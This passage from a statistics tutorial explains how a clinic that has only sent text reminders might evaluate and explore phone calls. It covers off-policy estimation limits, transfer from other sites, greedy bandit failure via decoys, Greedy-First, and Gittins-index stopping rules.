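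In a numerical example from the paper, the rule raised welfare by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best possible policy. The example uses the true limit on how fast outcomes change, which an organisation would have to guess. When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a tool that advises judges on releasing arrested people before trial, the data were too noisy to justify any change to its overall recommendations. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) covers organisations that use different cut-offs for different groups. It proves that, under its assumptions, the learned policy is no worse than the existing one, apart from an error that shrinks as more data are collected.

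A clinic that texts everybody has no cut-off, so the approximate propensity score of a call is 0 for every patient. Assuming a limit on how fast attendance changes doesn't help, because there are no observed calls to extrapolate from. The bounds for "always call" are therefore again 0 and 1.

### A known formula for rewards

If rewards follow a known type of formula, outcomes of one action may carry information about another. The simplest case is a linear model, which describes each action by a vector of features a and assumes that its mean reward is the inner product

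μ(a) = ⟨θ, a⟩ = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂,

where θ is unknown. Let the first feature be the reminder itself and the second be live conversation. A text is then (1, 0) and a call is (1, 1).

The log gives ⟨θ, (1, 0)⟩ = θ₁ = 0.60. The mean reward of a call is θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.60 + θ₂, and no record depends on θ₂. Calls have a mean of 0.70 if θ = (0.60, 0.10) and 0.50 if θ = (0.60, −0.10). Because attendance must lie between 0 and 1, θ₂ must lie between −0.60 and 0.40, the same range as the no-assumption bounds on the effect of switching to calls.

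The same holds for any logged action a and any alternative b. We can write b as c · a + v, where c is a number and v is perpendicular to a. Adding t · v to θ leaves ⟨θ, a⟩ unchanged, because ⟨v, a⟩ = 0, but changes ⟨θ, b⟩ by t · ‖v‖². The log therefore determines the value of b only if v is zero, which means b is a multiple of a. Otherwise, b can have any value that the limits on rewards allow.

A second logged action would help if its feature vector pointed in a different direction from the first. Suppose the clinic had also used recorded voice messages, described them as (1, 0.5) and found an attendance rate of 0.66. Then θ₂ would be 0.12 and the predicted rate for calls would be 0.72. This prediction relies on a recorded voice having exactly half the effect of a live conversation.

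A greater variety of patients does not make up for the lack of variety in actions if each action has its own parameters, as in the disjoint linear model that Tran-The and colleagues use. Suppose attendance after a text is 0.75 − 0.01 · distance in kilometres, and attendance after a call is u + w · distance. Data from texting patients at many distances can be used to estimate the 0.75 and the 0.01, but contain no information about u or w.

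Ben-Michael and colleagues give an example in which an additive formula can support withdrawing an action but not extending it. Suppose the clinic calls only patients who are both old and distant, and texts everybody else. Attendance after a text is 0.64 for young nearby patients, 0.54 for young distant ones and 0.60 for old nearby ones. If age and distance have separate, additive effects, attendance after a text would be 0.54 + 0.60 − 0.64 = 0.50 for old distant patients. The clinic should stop calling them if their attendance after a call is only 0.45. But it has called only this group, so the formula does not determine how well calls would work for the others.

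### Restricting actions, filling in rewards, restricting policies

Sachdeva and colleagues propose three remedies for logs in which some actions have no support. One is to forbid those actions by setting their probabilities to zero and scaling up the rest to sum to 1. For the clinic, the policy "call one in five" becomes "text everybody", because the remaining 0.8 is scaled up to 1. "Always call" leaves nothing to scale up, so the result is 0/0. The remedy can therefore return only the default action, whatever the value of a call.

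Another approach is to fill in the missing rewards. A cautious analyst can assign every unsupported action the lowest possible reward, which is 0 for a call, so texting ranks higher. A regression model can give a less pessimistic estimate, but here that estimate would only be an assumption.

The remaining remedy allows unsupported actions but limits the average probability that a policy gives them. With a limit of 0.05, the clinic could consider only policies that call at most 5% of patients. Since attendance is either 0 or 1, the IPS estimate of such a policy is too low by at most 0.05. The clinic still doesn't know whether the 5% should get calls.

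Sachdeva and colleagues compared these remedies on two datasets. In an image-recognition task, the action was to choose one of ten labels, and a correct label earned a reward of 1. The other task used records of credit-card transactions, with 20 features as the context and eight others as the rewards of eight actions. They set every logging probability below 0.01 to zero and made the logging policies increasingly concentrated, which increased the share of unsupported actions.

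Forbidding unsupported actions performed poorly on both datasets, probably because it often ruled out the best action. It also improved least with more data. Regression tended to do better than assuming the lowest reward. Restricting the policies and doubly robust estimation both did well on the two datasets, and the paper recommends restricting the policies because that does not depend on a regression model. On the image task, policies learned this way labelled about 88% of test images correctly when 43% of actions lacked support, and about 85% when 81% did.

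Those results do not carry over to a log with a single action. With 81% of actions unsupported, about two of the ten labels were still available for an average image, and they differed from image to image. A neural network could use the images where a label was available to learn when that label was right, then apply this to other images. The clinic has no patients from whom a model could learn how people respond to calls.

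### Evidence from other places

The clinic's log contains 10,000 texts and nothing else, so none of the methods so far can estimate the value of a call from evidence. Methods that use accidental variation or thresholds need some calls in the log, a linear formula determines values only for multiples of a text, and the three remedies return the default, an assumed number or a limit on the damage. The only remaining source of information is results from other clinics.

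Natsubori and colleagues developed a method for combining logs from several sites. It groups sites with similar average rewards and reweights their records to match the target site's cases and the new policy. A regression model then corrects for differences between sites. The target site need never have taken the new action, but some site in its group must have taken it in every context where the new policy would. The estimate is unbiased if the model also gets the differences between sites right:

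q_B(x, a) − q_T(x, a) = q̂_B(x, a) − q̂_T(x, a),

where q is the true mean reward, q̂ is the model's prediction, T is the target site and B is any other site in the group. The authors do not expect this to hold exactly in practice.

Suppose clinic B has attendance rates of 0.65 after a text and 0.72 after a call. Our clinic's rate after a text is 0.60, five percentage points lower. If the same gap applies to calls, our clinic can expect 0.67. It can measure the gap for texts, which both clinics send, but it can't check whether the gap is the same for calls.

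Natsubori and colleagues tested their method on data from a video app in which nearly all 1,411 users had watched every video. They created ten artificial sites with 100 records each. Their method had the lowest error even when 80% of the actions were new to the target site. But the sites differed only in their mix of users and their logging policies. A given user responded to a given video the same way at every site, so the experiment did not test whether effects carry over between sites where people respond differently.

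Trials of reminders give some idea of how well they work. Junod Perron, Dominicé Dao and colleagues (2013), in *Text-messaging versus telephone reminders to reduce missed appointments*, randomised 6,450 appointments in Geneva. Patients missed 11.7% of appointments after a text and 10.2% after a call, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The rates were 10.2% and 8.5% in the general clinic, and 17.1% and 17.0% in the substance abuse unit. Calls might therefore help in one unit and not the other, but the substance abuse unit had only about 1,300 appointments, so the margin of error there is about four percentage points. The caller spoke four languages and the texts were only in French, so part of any benefit from calls may have come from the language.

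Two reviews cover more settings. Hasvold and Wootton (2011), in *Use of telephone and SMS reminders to improve attendance at hospital appointments*, found that manual calls reduced missed appointments by 39% and automated reminders by 29%. *The Effectiveness of Mobile-Health Technologies to Improve Health Care Service Delivery Processes* pooled trials that compared texts with other reminders, such as letters and calls. Attendance after a text was 0.98 times that after the other reminders, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.02. Our clinic can turn each result into a prediction for calls:

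| Evidence | What the clinic assumes will carry over | Predicted attendance after a call |
|---|---|---|
| Junod Perron and colleagues | Calls reduce missed appointments by 1.5 percentage points | 61.5% |
| Junod Perron and colleagues | Calls reduce missed appointments by 13% of the rate after texts | 65.1% |
| Hasvold and Wootton | Calls prevent 39% of missed appointments and texts 29% | 65.6% |
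| *The Effectiveness of Mobile-Health Technologies to Improve Health Care Service Delivery Processes* | Attendance after a text is 0.98 times that after a call | 61.2% |

All four predictions are slightly above the 60% for texts, and their range is much narrower than 0% to 100%. But the Geneva trial alone gives either 61.5% or 65.1%, depending on whether the clinic applies the trial's difference or its ratio. These two predictions differ so much because our clinic's patients miss 40% of their appointments, while Geneva's missed about 11%.

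Results also conflict for calls to patients whom a model has flagged as likely to miss an appointment. *Prediction without intervention* cites a review of eight studies, including three randomised trials of such calls. In those three, calls multiplied the rate of missed appointments by a median of 0.61. In *From prediction to practice*, hospital staff called 274 such patients before MRI scans. The patients they called missed 21.9% of their appointments, compared with 22.0% in a control group of 460. With our clinic's missed-appointment rate of 40%, we would expect 76% attendance after a call if we applied the review's figure, but 60%, the same as after a text, if we relied on the MRI study.

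## Why does picking whatever looks best so far leave the default in place?

Based on the trials at other clinics, we would expect between 60% and 76% of our clinic's patients to attend after a call. Suppose the clinic picks a starting estimate of that attendance rate and then always does whatever looks best so far. It will call the next patient if it starts at 65%, but if it starts at 50% it will never make a call, so it will never learn from its records whether calling would have been better.

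### The greedy algorithm on the clinic's log

A *greedy algorithm* only exploits. Before each decision it estimates the mean reward of every action, picks the action with the highest estimate, and then updates that estimate with the reward it receives. For texts, the clinic's first estimate is 6,000/10,000 = 0.60. For calls the average is 0/0, so the clinic has to supply a starting value. It can, for example, use the mean of a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the clinic believes about the attendance rate before it has any data.

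If a clinic considers every attendance rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for calls, its prior mean for calls is 0.50. The algorithm sends a text because the estimate for texts, 0.60, is higher. The outcome changes that estimate slightly and leaves the estimate for calls at 0.50, so the algorithm sends another text next time. It would switch to calls only if the estimate for texts fell below 0.50, which would take more than 2,000 missed appointments in a row or a long period in which attendance after texts stayed well below its old level.

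The algorithm therefore has the same regret as a clinic that texts everybody. If calls would bring in 70% of patients, it loses about 1,000 attended appointments for every 10,000 decisions. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of decisions is called *linear regret*.

The deadlock also arises when users choose for themselves. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) points out that users would at first take only the action with the highest prior mean, so they need an incentive to try any other action even once.

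### Optimistic starting values

The clinic could start calls at a higher value. A common prior for a rate is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) works like a record of a attended and b missed imaginary calls, so after N real calls with S attended, the estimate is

(a + S) / (a + b + N).

Beta(7, 3) gives a starting estimate of 0.70, and the greedy algorithm begins by calling. If the first patient misses the appointment, the estimate falls to 7/11 = 0.64. If the second does too, it falls to 7/12 = 0.58, which is below 0.60, and the algorithm goes back to texts. When the true rate is 0.70, the first two patients both miss their appointments with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

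A later run of bad luck can have the same effect. The probability that the estimate for calls ever falls below 0.60 is about 0.32. The algorithm would then return to calls only if the average for texts fell below that estimate, which is unlikely because the average already includes 10,000 texts. The table compares several starting points.

| Starting point for calls | Chance of going back to texts if calls bring in 70% | Average loss per 10,000 appointments in that case | Average number of calls before giving up if calls bring in 50% |
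|---|---|---|---|
| Prior mean of 0.50 | Never calls | 1,000 | 0 |
| One trial call and no prior | 69% | About 690 | About 4 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 32% | About 320 | About 13 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 0.01% | Less than 1 | About 100 |

Beta(70, 30) has the same mean as Beta(7, 3) but ten times as many imaginary calls, so it almost removes the risk. If calls are worse, the clinic loses about 10 attended appointments, an average of a tenth of an appointment for each of the 100 calls. But a clinic that adopts this prior without believing it, just to give calls a fair chance, has in effect decided to explore.

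Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, analyse this trade-off for greedy algorithms that add α imaginary successes and β imaginary trials to every action. Their algorithm first tries each action once. For two actions with true rates p₁ > p₂, and when the added numbers are large, the probability of settling permanently on the worse one is approximately

½ · exp{ −2(α − p₁β)(p₁ − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₁)] }.

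With rates of 0.70 and 0.60 and β = 0, the formula gives a risk of 0.4% for α = 5 and 0.004% for α = 10. Staying too long with the worse action before dropping it loses at most about α − p₁β attended appointments, so this bound rises from 5 to 10. The risk falls exponentially as α grows but never reaches zero, so regret is still linear in the very long run. Zhou and colleagues argue that this trade-off can be worthwhile over a fixed horizon, because an algorithm that never stops exploring keeps losing reward by doing so. In their simulations, well-tuned versions matched or beat leading algorithms that explore deliberately.

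Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, reach a compatible result for people who choose one after another and see all earlier outcomes. A fixed amount of optimism makes it less likely that nearly everyone ends up with the worse action, but does not rule this out. Pessimism, meaning judging each action by its lower confidence bound, does not help.

A batch of initial trials gives less protection than it seems to. Earlier arguments relied on the case in which every trial of the better action fails, which has a probability of about 6 in a million for ten calls at a rate of 0.70. Banihashem and colleagues prove that when the two rates are close together, the greedy algorithm fails with a probability of at least the order of 1/√N₀ after N₀ initial trials of each action. Suppose calls bring in 62% of patients and the clinic makes 100 calls. About 30% of the time,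 the average will be below the 0.60 rate for texts, and a greedy clinic would then return to texts. It would lose only about 200 attended appointments per 10,000, because the actions are so similar.

### Decoys

The clinic's deadlock depends on the assumption that the outcomes of texts carry no information about calls. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) study the case where one action's outcomes can carry information about another's. They represent each possible state of the world with a *reward function* f, which gives the mean reward of every action. The learner knows a set F of reward functions that contains the true one, f*. In each round, the greedy algorithm finds the function in F that best fits the data by least squares and takes the action with the highest mean reward under that function.

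Whether picking the action that looks best so far works depends on a property called *self-identifiability*. A suboptimal action a is self-identifiable if a is suboptimal under every function f in F with f(a) = f*(a). In other words, knowing the action's exact mean reward is enough to know that some other action is better. The problem is self-identifiable if all its suboptimal actions are.

When it does not hold, F contains a *decoy*. This is a reward function f_dec whose best action, a_dec, satisfies

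f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*),

where a* is the truly best action. The decoy and the truth agree about a_dec, so taking that action over and over cannot tell them apart. But under the decoy, a_dec is the best choice.

In the clinic's two worlds, suppose the true function is "text 0.6, call 0.7" and F also contains "text 0.6, call 0.5". The second function is a decoy for the first because its best action is the text and both functions give the text a mean of 0.6. More generally, if the clinic knows only that the call's rate lies between 0 and 1, every call rate below 0.6 gives a decoy.

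If the clinic knew that the two rates add up to 1.3, the decoy "text 0.6, call 0.5" would no longer belong to F, because its rates add up to 1.1. A text rate of 0.6 would then imply a call rate of 0.7, and the greedy algorithm would start calling without ever having tried a call. A clinic probably couldn't know this sum, though. The earlier additive formula does not help, because the text's rate does not determine the separate effect of live conversation. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all cases of several common reward structures, including linear ones.

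Their Theorem 3 has two parts. If the problem is self-identifiable, the expected regret after t rounds is at most

T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t),

where T₀ is the number of initial "warm-up" rounds, K is the number of actions and Γ is the smallest nonzero difference between f* and any other function in F on any action. The expression O(log t) stands for a quantity that grows no faster than the logarithm of t. This part holds for any warm-up data, so a log of 10,000 texts is enough.

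The other part concerns problems with a decoy. If the warm-up data consist of one sample of each action, then with some positive probability p_dec the greedy algorithm takes the decoy action in every later round. Expected regret is then at least

(t − T₀) · p_dec · [f*(a*) − f*(a_dec)],

which is linear in t.

The proof combines two events. In the first, the warm-up samples of all other actions are close to their values under the decoy. For the clinic, the one sample from a call would have to lie within 0.1 of 0.5. The theorem assumes normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1, so when the true mean is 0.7 this happens about 8% of the time. In the second event, the average reward of the decoy action stays close to its true mean forever. When both events occur, the decoy fits the data best after the warm-up, so the algorithm takes the decoy action. That produces no new data on the other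 actions, so the decoy still fits best in every later round. The events concern different actions, so they are independent, and the probability of both is the product of two positive numbers.

Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the guaranteed value of p_dec can be extremely small. With attendance scored as 0 or 1, the clinic's risk is much larger. If F contains only the two functions above and the clinic makes one trial call, a missed appointment gives an average of 0, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.7, so the algorithm selects the decoy and texts everybody. This happens 30% of the time, and later failures raise the total to the 69% in the table.

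The failure theorem assumes one warm-up sample of each action, so it doesn't cover a clinic with no calls in its log. Both functions fit a log containing only texts equally well, so least squares produces a tie. The clinic has to break the tie with a rule or a prior. If that favours the decoy, the algorithm never makes a call and is certain to fail, even without bad luck.

Running more initial trials does not remove the problem in general. According to *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026), for any number of trials fixed in advance, some set of success rates causes greedy choice afterwards to have linear regret. How much this matters depends on how far apart the rates are, as the 62% example shows.

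Slivkins and colleagues add that when greedy choice succeeds, little of the success is due to greedy choice itself, because any algorithm that stops taking an action once the data have identified it as suboptimal would also succeed on a self-identifiable problem.

### Patients who differ

The case for greedy choice is stronger when the best action depends on the patient. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) study a model in which patient t has a context vector Xₜ and action i has an unknown vector βᵢ. The reward is Xₜ · βᵢ plus random noise. The greedy algorithm estimates each βᵢ by ordinary least squares and gives each patient the action with the highest predicted reward.

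Their main condition, *covariate diversity*, requires a positive number λ₀ such that for every vector u,

λ_min( E[ X Xᵀ · 1{X · u ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀.

The indicator 1{X · u ≥ 0} keeps only the patients on one side of a dividing plane through the origin. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures how much information their contexts provide in the least informative direction. The condition therefore requires that, for every such plane, the patients on each side vary in every direction.

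Let u be the estimated vector for calls minus the estimated vector for texts. The algorithm calls the patients with X · u > 0. Under covariate diversity, these are at least a share λ₀/x_max² of patients, where x_max is the maximum length of a context vector. The same holds for texts. Each action therefore keeps receiving patients, whatever the current estimates are, and these patients are varied enough for the estimates to converge to the truth. Bastani and colleagues prove that with two actions, and under some further standard conditions, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. No algorithm can achieve slower growth in this setting.

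Suppose the clinic records one number x per patient, the distance from the clinic relative to the average, scaled so that patients are spread evenly from −1 to 1. It measures rewards as attendance minus 0.60. In the log, a text's reward is −0.08x, and the clinic starts its estimate of the call's coefficient at 0. The algorithm predicts 0 for a call and −0.08x for a text, so it calls every patient who lives farther away than average. The clinic therefore learns about calls without ever choosing an action that looks worse. Here λ₀ is 1/6, which guarantees that at least a sixth of patients get a call, and half actually do.

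But this model assumes that a patient at the average distance is equally likely to attend after a call and after a text, because both predictions are 0 when x = 0. The clinic doesn't know whether that's true, so it has to allow for a general difference between the actions by adding an intercept, a constant 1 in every context vector. Bastani and colleagues note that this violates covariate diversity. If u has a negative number in the intercept's position and 0 everywhere else, X · u is negative for every patient, so all patients are on the same side of the plane.

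With an intercept, the clinic could start by predicting attendance of 0.50 for every patient after a call. Its predictions for texts would run from 0.52 for the most distant patients to 0.68 for the nearest. Texting would look better for every patient, so the algorithm would never call.

Slivkins and colleagues also analyze problems with contexts, with similar results. In linear models, sufficiently varied contexts make the problem self-identifiable. But they construct decoys for cases where one action has a feature that no other action shares. A call is such an action if only calls involve a live conversation.

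Variety among the actions can also replace deliberate exploration. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes how choosing greedily produces "free" exploration when there are very many actions, but the clinic has only two.

### Greedy-First

Bastani and colleagues designed the *Greedy-First* algorithm for organisations that don't know whether their contexts are varied enough. It is purely greedy for the first t₀ decisions. After each later decision t, it computes the matrix Σ X Xᵀ for each action over the patients who received that action, and checks whether the smallest eigenvalue is at least λ₀t/4. If any action falls short, it switches permanently to OLS Bandit, an algorithm that deliberately samples every action from time to time. Greedy-First's regret grows logarithmically even without covariate diversity.

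In simulations with two actions, three context variables and 10,000 decisions, Bastani and colleagues compared these algorithms over 1,000 randomly generated problems per setting. With covariate diversity, greedy choice had the lowest regret, and Greedy-First matched it because it never switched to exploring. When they added an intercept, greedy choice had linear regret on average. Greedy-First then did best, although it switched in only 69 of the 1,000 runs in one setting and 139 in another. Greedy choice worked in many of the runs, so exploring in all of them would have been wasteful, but its regret in the runs where it failed was large enough to make its average performance very poor.

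They also used four health datasets, in which the action was to choose a class or a drug dose and a correct choice earned 1:

- On recordings of brain activity and of eye movements, greedy choice and Greedy-First did best.
- On fetal heart-rate data, greedy choice got stuck, and Greedy-First did best.
- On doses of the blood thinner warfarin, greedy choice did best even though it never gave any patient the high dose.

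Very few patients in the warfarin data needed the high dose, so ignoring it reduced average performance only slightly over a short horizon. Bastani and colleagues observe that the other algorithms would eventually outperform greedy choice with more patients, and that greedy choice would perform poorly if mistakes with high-dose patients were weighted more heavily.

These results don't start from a record that contains only the default action, as the clinic does. The basic greedy algorithm starts with an estimate of 0 for every action and breaks ties at random. An estimate stays at 0 until its action has at least as many observations as there are context variables, so the early choices are essentially random. For problems without covariate diversity, Bastani and colleagues give each action a few randomly chosen patients at the start. Least squares needs at least three patients per action to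 fit an intercept and coefficients for age and distance.

The clinic's log contains 10,000 patients who were texted and none who were called. It also removes the random ties, because texts now start with an accurate estimate of about 0.60. If calls start at 0, the greedy rule will always choose texts. After t₀ decisions without a call, the matrix for calls contains only zeros, so its smallest eigenvalue is 0 and Greedy-First switches to OLS Bandit, which deliberately calls some patients.

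## When is one trial of an unknown alternative worth its cost?

A greedy clinic whose initial estimate for calls is 0.50 never makes one, because it compares only the next patient's chances. It ignores later patients, who could also get calls if the first ones went well. The standard model for weighing a trial against its later benefit is the *one-armed bandit*, which has one known and one unknown arm. According to Jacko, Bellman first put the problem in Bayesian form in 1956.

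The clinic's known payoff is 0.60, the attendance rate after a text. Suppose the clinic again considers every attendance rate after a call equally likely. Under this uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), a first call yields 0.1 fewer attended appointments in expectation than a text.

### Working backwards from the last patient

*Backward induction* solves the last decision first and uses the answer to solve the one before it. Let W(s, f, m) be the most the clinic can expect to gain, compared with texting everybody, when m patients remain and its belief about calls is Beta(s, f). With p = s/(s + f) as the current estimate for calls,

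W(s, f, m) = max{ 0, p − 0.6 + p · W(s + 1, f, m − 1) + (1 − p) · W(s, f + 1, m − 1) }.

The 0 stands for texting every remaining patient. The other expression is the immediate gain or loss from a call, plus the expected gain from later patients after a success or a failure. A success raises the first estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, and a failure lowers it to 1/3.

**One patient left.** A call loses 0.1, so the clinic texts.

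Suppose two patients are left and the clinic calls the first. If that patient attends, calling the second instead of texting gains 2/3 − 0.6 = 0.067 expected attendances. If not, the clinic texts the second. Starting with a call therefore changes the expected total by −0.1 + ½ × 0.067 = −0.067 compared with texting both.

With three patients left, a second call after a successful first call again gains 0.067. If the second call also succeeds (probability 2/3), the estimate rises to 3/4 and a third call gains 0.15. If it fails, the estimate falls to 1/2 and the clinic texts the last patient. The expected gain from the last two patients is therefore 0.067 + 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.167. After a failed first call, the clinic texts both. Calling the first patient changes the expected total by −0.1 + ½ × 0.167 = −0.017.

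With four patients left, the last two are worth 0.15 + 3/4 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.30 after two successes, and the last three are worth 0.067 + 2/3 × 0.30 = 0.267 after one success. Starting with a call now changes the total by −0.1 + ½ × 0.267 = +0.033.

| Patients left | Expected attendance, starting with a call | Expected attendance, texting everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 1.133 | 1.200 |
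| 3 | 1.783 | 1.800 |
| 4 | 2.433 | 2.400 |

### Horizon, spread and the way back

The expected benefit of a trial grows with the number of patients who come after it, while the expected loss during the trial stays the same. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 patients to come, calls 100 of them and then uses whichever action has the higher estimated attendance rate for the rest. Under the uniform prior, the clinic loses 10 attended appointments on average during the 100 calls. It gains about 780 among the later patients, compared with using the default for all of them, so the net gain is about 770.

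The spread of the prior matters because a trial can help only if its result might change what the clinic does. A clinic that is certain that calls have a success rate of 0.50 should never try one, however many patients it expects. Beta(2, 2) has the same mean as the uniform prior but puts less weight on extreme rates, and under it a first call is worthwhile only when at least seven patients remain. With Beta(50, 50), which is like having seen 50 successes in 100 calls, even a clinic that could learn the true rate without a trial would gain only about 0.0004 per patient. It would need more than 200 patients to make up the expected loss of 0.1 from a first call.

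*Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (Yu, 2011) proves that, for a broad class of rewards, an unknown arm becomes more attractive as its prior mean rises, and also as the prior's weight falls while the mean stays the same.

The freedom to return to texts is just as important. If the clinic had to choose one action for all four patients, calls would yield 2.0 and texts 2.4. If it could try one call but then had to use the same action for the other three patients, the expected gain would be −0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.067, which is zero. The gain of 0.033 comes entirely from being able to go back to texts if the first call succeeds and the second fails.

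Scully and Terenin (2025) show the same effect in *The Gittins Index* with a problem called Pandora's box. Someone has opened a box containing a prize of 10 and may keep only one prize. Opening a second box costs 1 and reveals either 14 or 0 with equal probability. Opening it gives an expected value of ½ × 14 + ½ × 10 − 1 = 11, which is more than 10, because the first prize is still available if the second box contains 0. Without the first prize, the second box would be worth only ½ × 14 − 1 = 6.

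### When to stop calling

If rewards are independent and identically distributed, the clinic learns nothing new about either action by sending a text. Its estimate for calls stays the same, but one fewer patient remains to benefit from a trial, so a call that was not worthwhile before the text is not worthwhile afterwards. The clinic should therefore make all its calls first, and it only has to decide when to stop calling.

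Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, prove this for success-or-failure rewards when the weights on successive patients are *regular*. If bⱼ is the total weight of patient j and everyone after, regularity means that

(bⱼ₊₁)² ≥ bⱼ · bⱼ₊₂ for every j.

Equal weights up to a fixed horizon satisfy this condition, as do weights that shrink by a constant factor. Suppose instead that the next patient's appointment counts ten times as much as each of the four after it. Calling the next patient would then have an expected loss of 1, which is more than the other four could make up for. The clinic should text that patient and call the following one, moving from the known action to the unknown one.

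The reduction to a stopping problem also fails if patients gradually stop reading texts. The attendance rate after a text would then fall, and calls that were not worthwhile in January could be worthwhile in June.

### The Gittins index

The *Gittins index* of an unknown action is the known reward that would leave a decision-maker indifferent between trying the action and taking that reward from then on. The clinic should call if the attendance rate for texts is below the index for calling, and text if it is above.

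The usual definition has no fixed horizon. It multiplies the reward of each later decision by a discount factor γ, so that with γ = 0.99 each patient counts 1% less than the one before, and all patients together count as much as 100 undiscounted ones. For calls with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the index is

G = max over τ of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1) ] / E[ 1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1) ],

where τ is a rule for when to stop, based on the outcomes so far, that allows at least one call. The index is therefore the best average reward per call that the clinic can expect if it is free to stop. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, computes it by guessing a known reward, working backwards as above, and raising or lowering the guess until the trial is worth exactly nothing.

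*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives an index of 0.8699 for a uniform prior and γ = 0.99. A clinic with this prior and discount factor should try a call even if 86% of patients already attend after a text. The expected immediate reward makes up 0.50 of the index, and the value of learning makes up the other 0.3699.

Their figures also give a stopping rule for texts at 0.60. The index falls to 0.7005 after one failed call and to 0.5671 after two, so the clinic goes back to texts if the first two patients both miss their appointments. During the first eight calls, the clinic stops calling as soon as failures outnumber successes by two. If calls really bring in 70% of patients, it will stop within those eight calls about 16% of the time and never discover its mistake. The rule is still optimal on average under its prior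 and discounting, because the risk of losing a good alternative is offset by less time spent on bad ones.

A longer horizon makes the clinic more persistent, but only slowly. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies normally distributed rewards and beliefs. With m decisions left, he proves that the index exceeds the estimate by at most

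σ · √(2 ln β), with β = m/(ln m)^1.5,

where σ is the standard deviation of the current belief. This limit is about 2.2σ for 100 decisions and 3.4σ for 10,000.

The index also helps a clinic with several untried alternatives. If the arms are independent and the discount factor is constant, the clinic can compute each index separately, and always taking the action with the highest index is optimal. Looking only one step ahead can give the wrong order, as Scully and Terenin show by adding a third box to their example. The new box also costs 1 to open, and contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. Opening one more box and then stopping would gain 1 with the 14-or-0 box and 0.6 with the new one. But the new box has the higher index, 13 compared with 12, and opening it first yields 11.4 in total instead of 11.3.

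With a finite horizon, the index rule remains optimal when one arm is known and the other is unknown. It is not exactly optimal when two or more arms are unknown, although Lattimore finds that it performs well.

The Gittins index counts only the rewards that follow a trial, but a clinic may also want firm evidence of which treatment is better. Villar and colleagues simulated clinical trials in which 148 patients each received one of two treatments, with true success rates of 0.3 and 0.5. The Gittins rule produced 70 successes on average, compared with 59 under equal randomisation. But a statistical test detected the difference between the treatments in only 36% of trials under the Gittins rule, compared with 81% under equal randomisation. This was because the Gittins rule gave the worse treatment to too few patients to estimate that treatment's success rate precisely.

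### Woodroofe's problem

Once patients differ, a text for one patient and a call for the next may both be right, so the clinic no longer faces a simple stopping problem. Woodroofe introduced a model of this case in 1979, and Goldenshluger and Zeevi revisit it. Each patient has a known number X. The extra reward from the unknown action, compared with the known one, is

Y = X − θ + ε,

where θ is an unknown threshold and ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The best policy is to call exactly those patients with X ≥ θ.

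Suppose X rises with distance, from 0 for the clinic's nearest patients to 0.2 for the most distant, and θ is 0.1. A call then lowers attendance by ten percentage points for the nearest patients and raises it by ten for the most distant. The model treats attendance after a text as known, and the clinic can estimate it at each distance from its log. Only θ is unknown in the model, so the clinic must assume how fast the benefit of a call rises with distance. The model's normal noise is only a rough fit for a reward of 0 or 1.

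The clinic estimates θ by averaging X − Y over the patients it has called. A *myopic*, or greedy, policy then calls a patient if X is at least the current estimate, θ̂. After ten calls, θ̂ has a standard error of about 0.15, so θ̂ could easily be 0.25. Since no patient has an X that high, the clinic would make no more calls and θ̂ would never change.

Goldenshluger and Zeevi propose two policies that avoid this:

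- The *nearly-myopic* policy lowers the bar for a call. It calls a patient if X ≥ θ̂ − δₜ/√T, where T is the number of calls so far and δₜ grows slowly with the number of decisions t. Their theorem uses δₜ = 2σ√(3 ln t).
- The *forced-sampling* policy is myopic except at preset times, when it calls whoever comes next. These times are the whole-number parts of e^(qt) for t = 2, 3, 4 and so on, plus the first decision, so they become rarer and rarer. With q = 1/12, as in their simulations, the clinic would make at most about 110 forced calls in 10,000 appointments, and only about eight of those in the second half.

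How much regret is unavoidable depends on how many patients are close to the threshold. Goldenshluger and Zeevi describe this with a number α, such that for small x

P(θ − x ≤ X ≤ θ + x) ≤ C · x^α.

If patients are spread evenly around the threshold, α is 1. The fewer patients there are close to the threshold, the larger α is.

A rough calculation shows how the total loss depends on α. After t decisions, the error in θ̂ is about 1/√t. The clinic makes mistakes mainly with patients within that distance of the threshold, who make up about t^(−α/2) of all patients. The loss from each mistake is at most about 1/√t, because the two actions are almost equally good near the threshold. The expected loss at decision t is therefore about t^(−(1+α)/2). Over n decisions, the total expected loss stays bounded if α > 1, grows like ln n if α = 1, and grows like n^((1−α)/2) if α < 1.

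| Patients near the threshold | Regret of the nearly-myopic policy | Regret of the forced-sampling policy |
|---|---|---|
| Few (α > 1) | Bounded | At most of order ln n |
| Evenly spread (α = 1) | At most of order (ln n)² | At most of order ln n |
| Many (α < 1) | At most of order n^((1−α)/2) · (ln n)^((1+α)/2) | At most of order n^((1−α)/2) |

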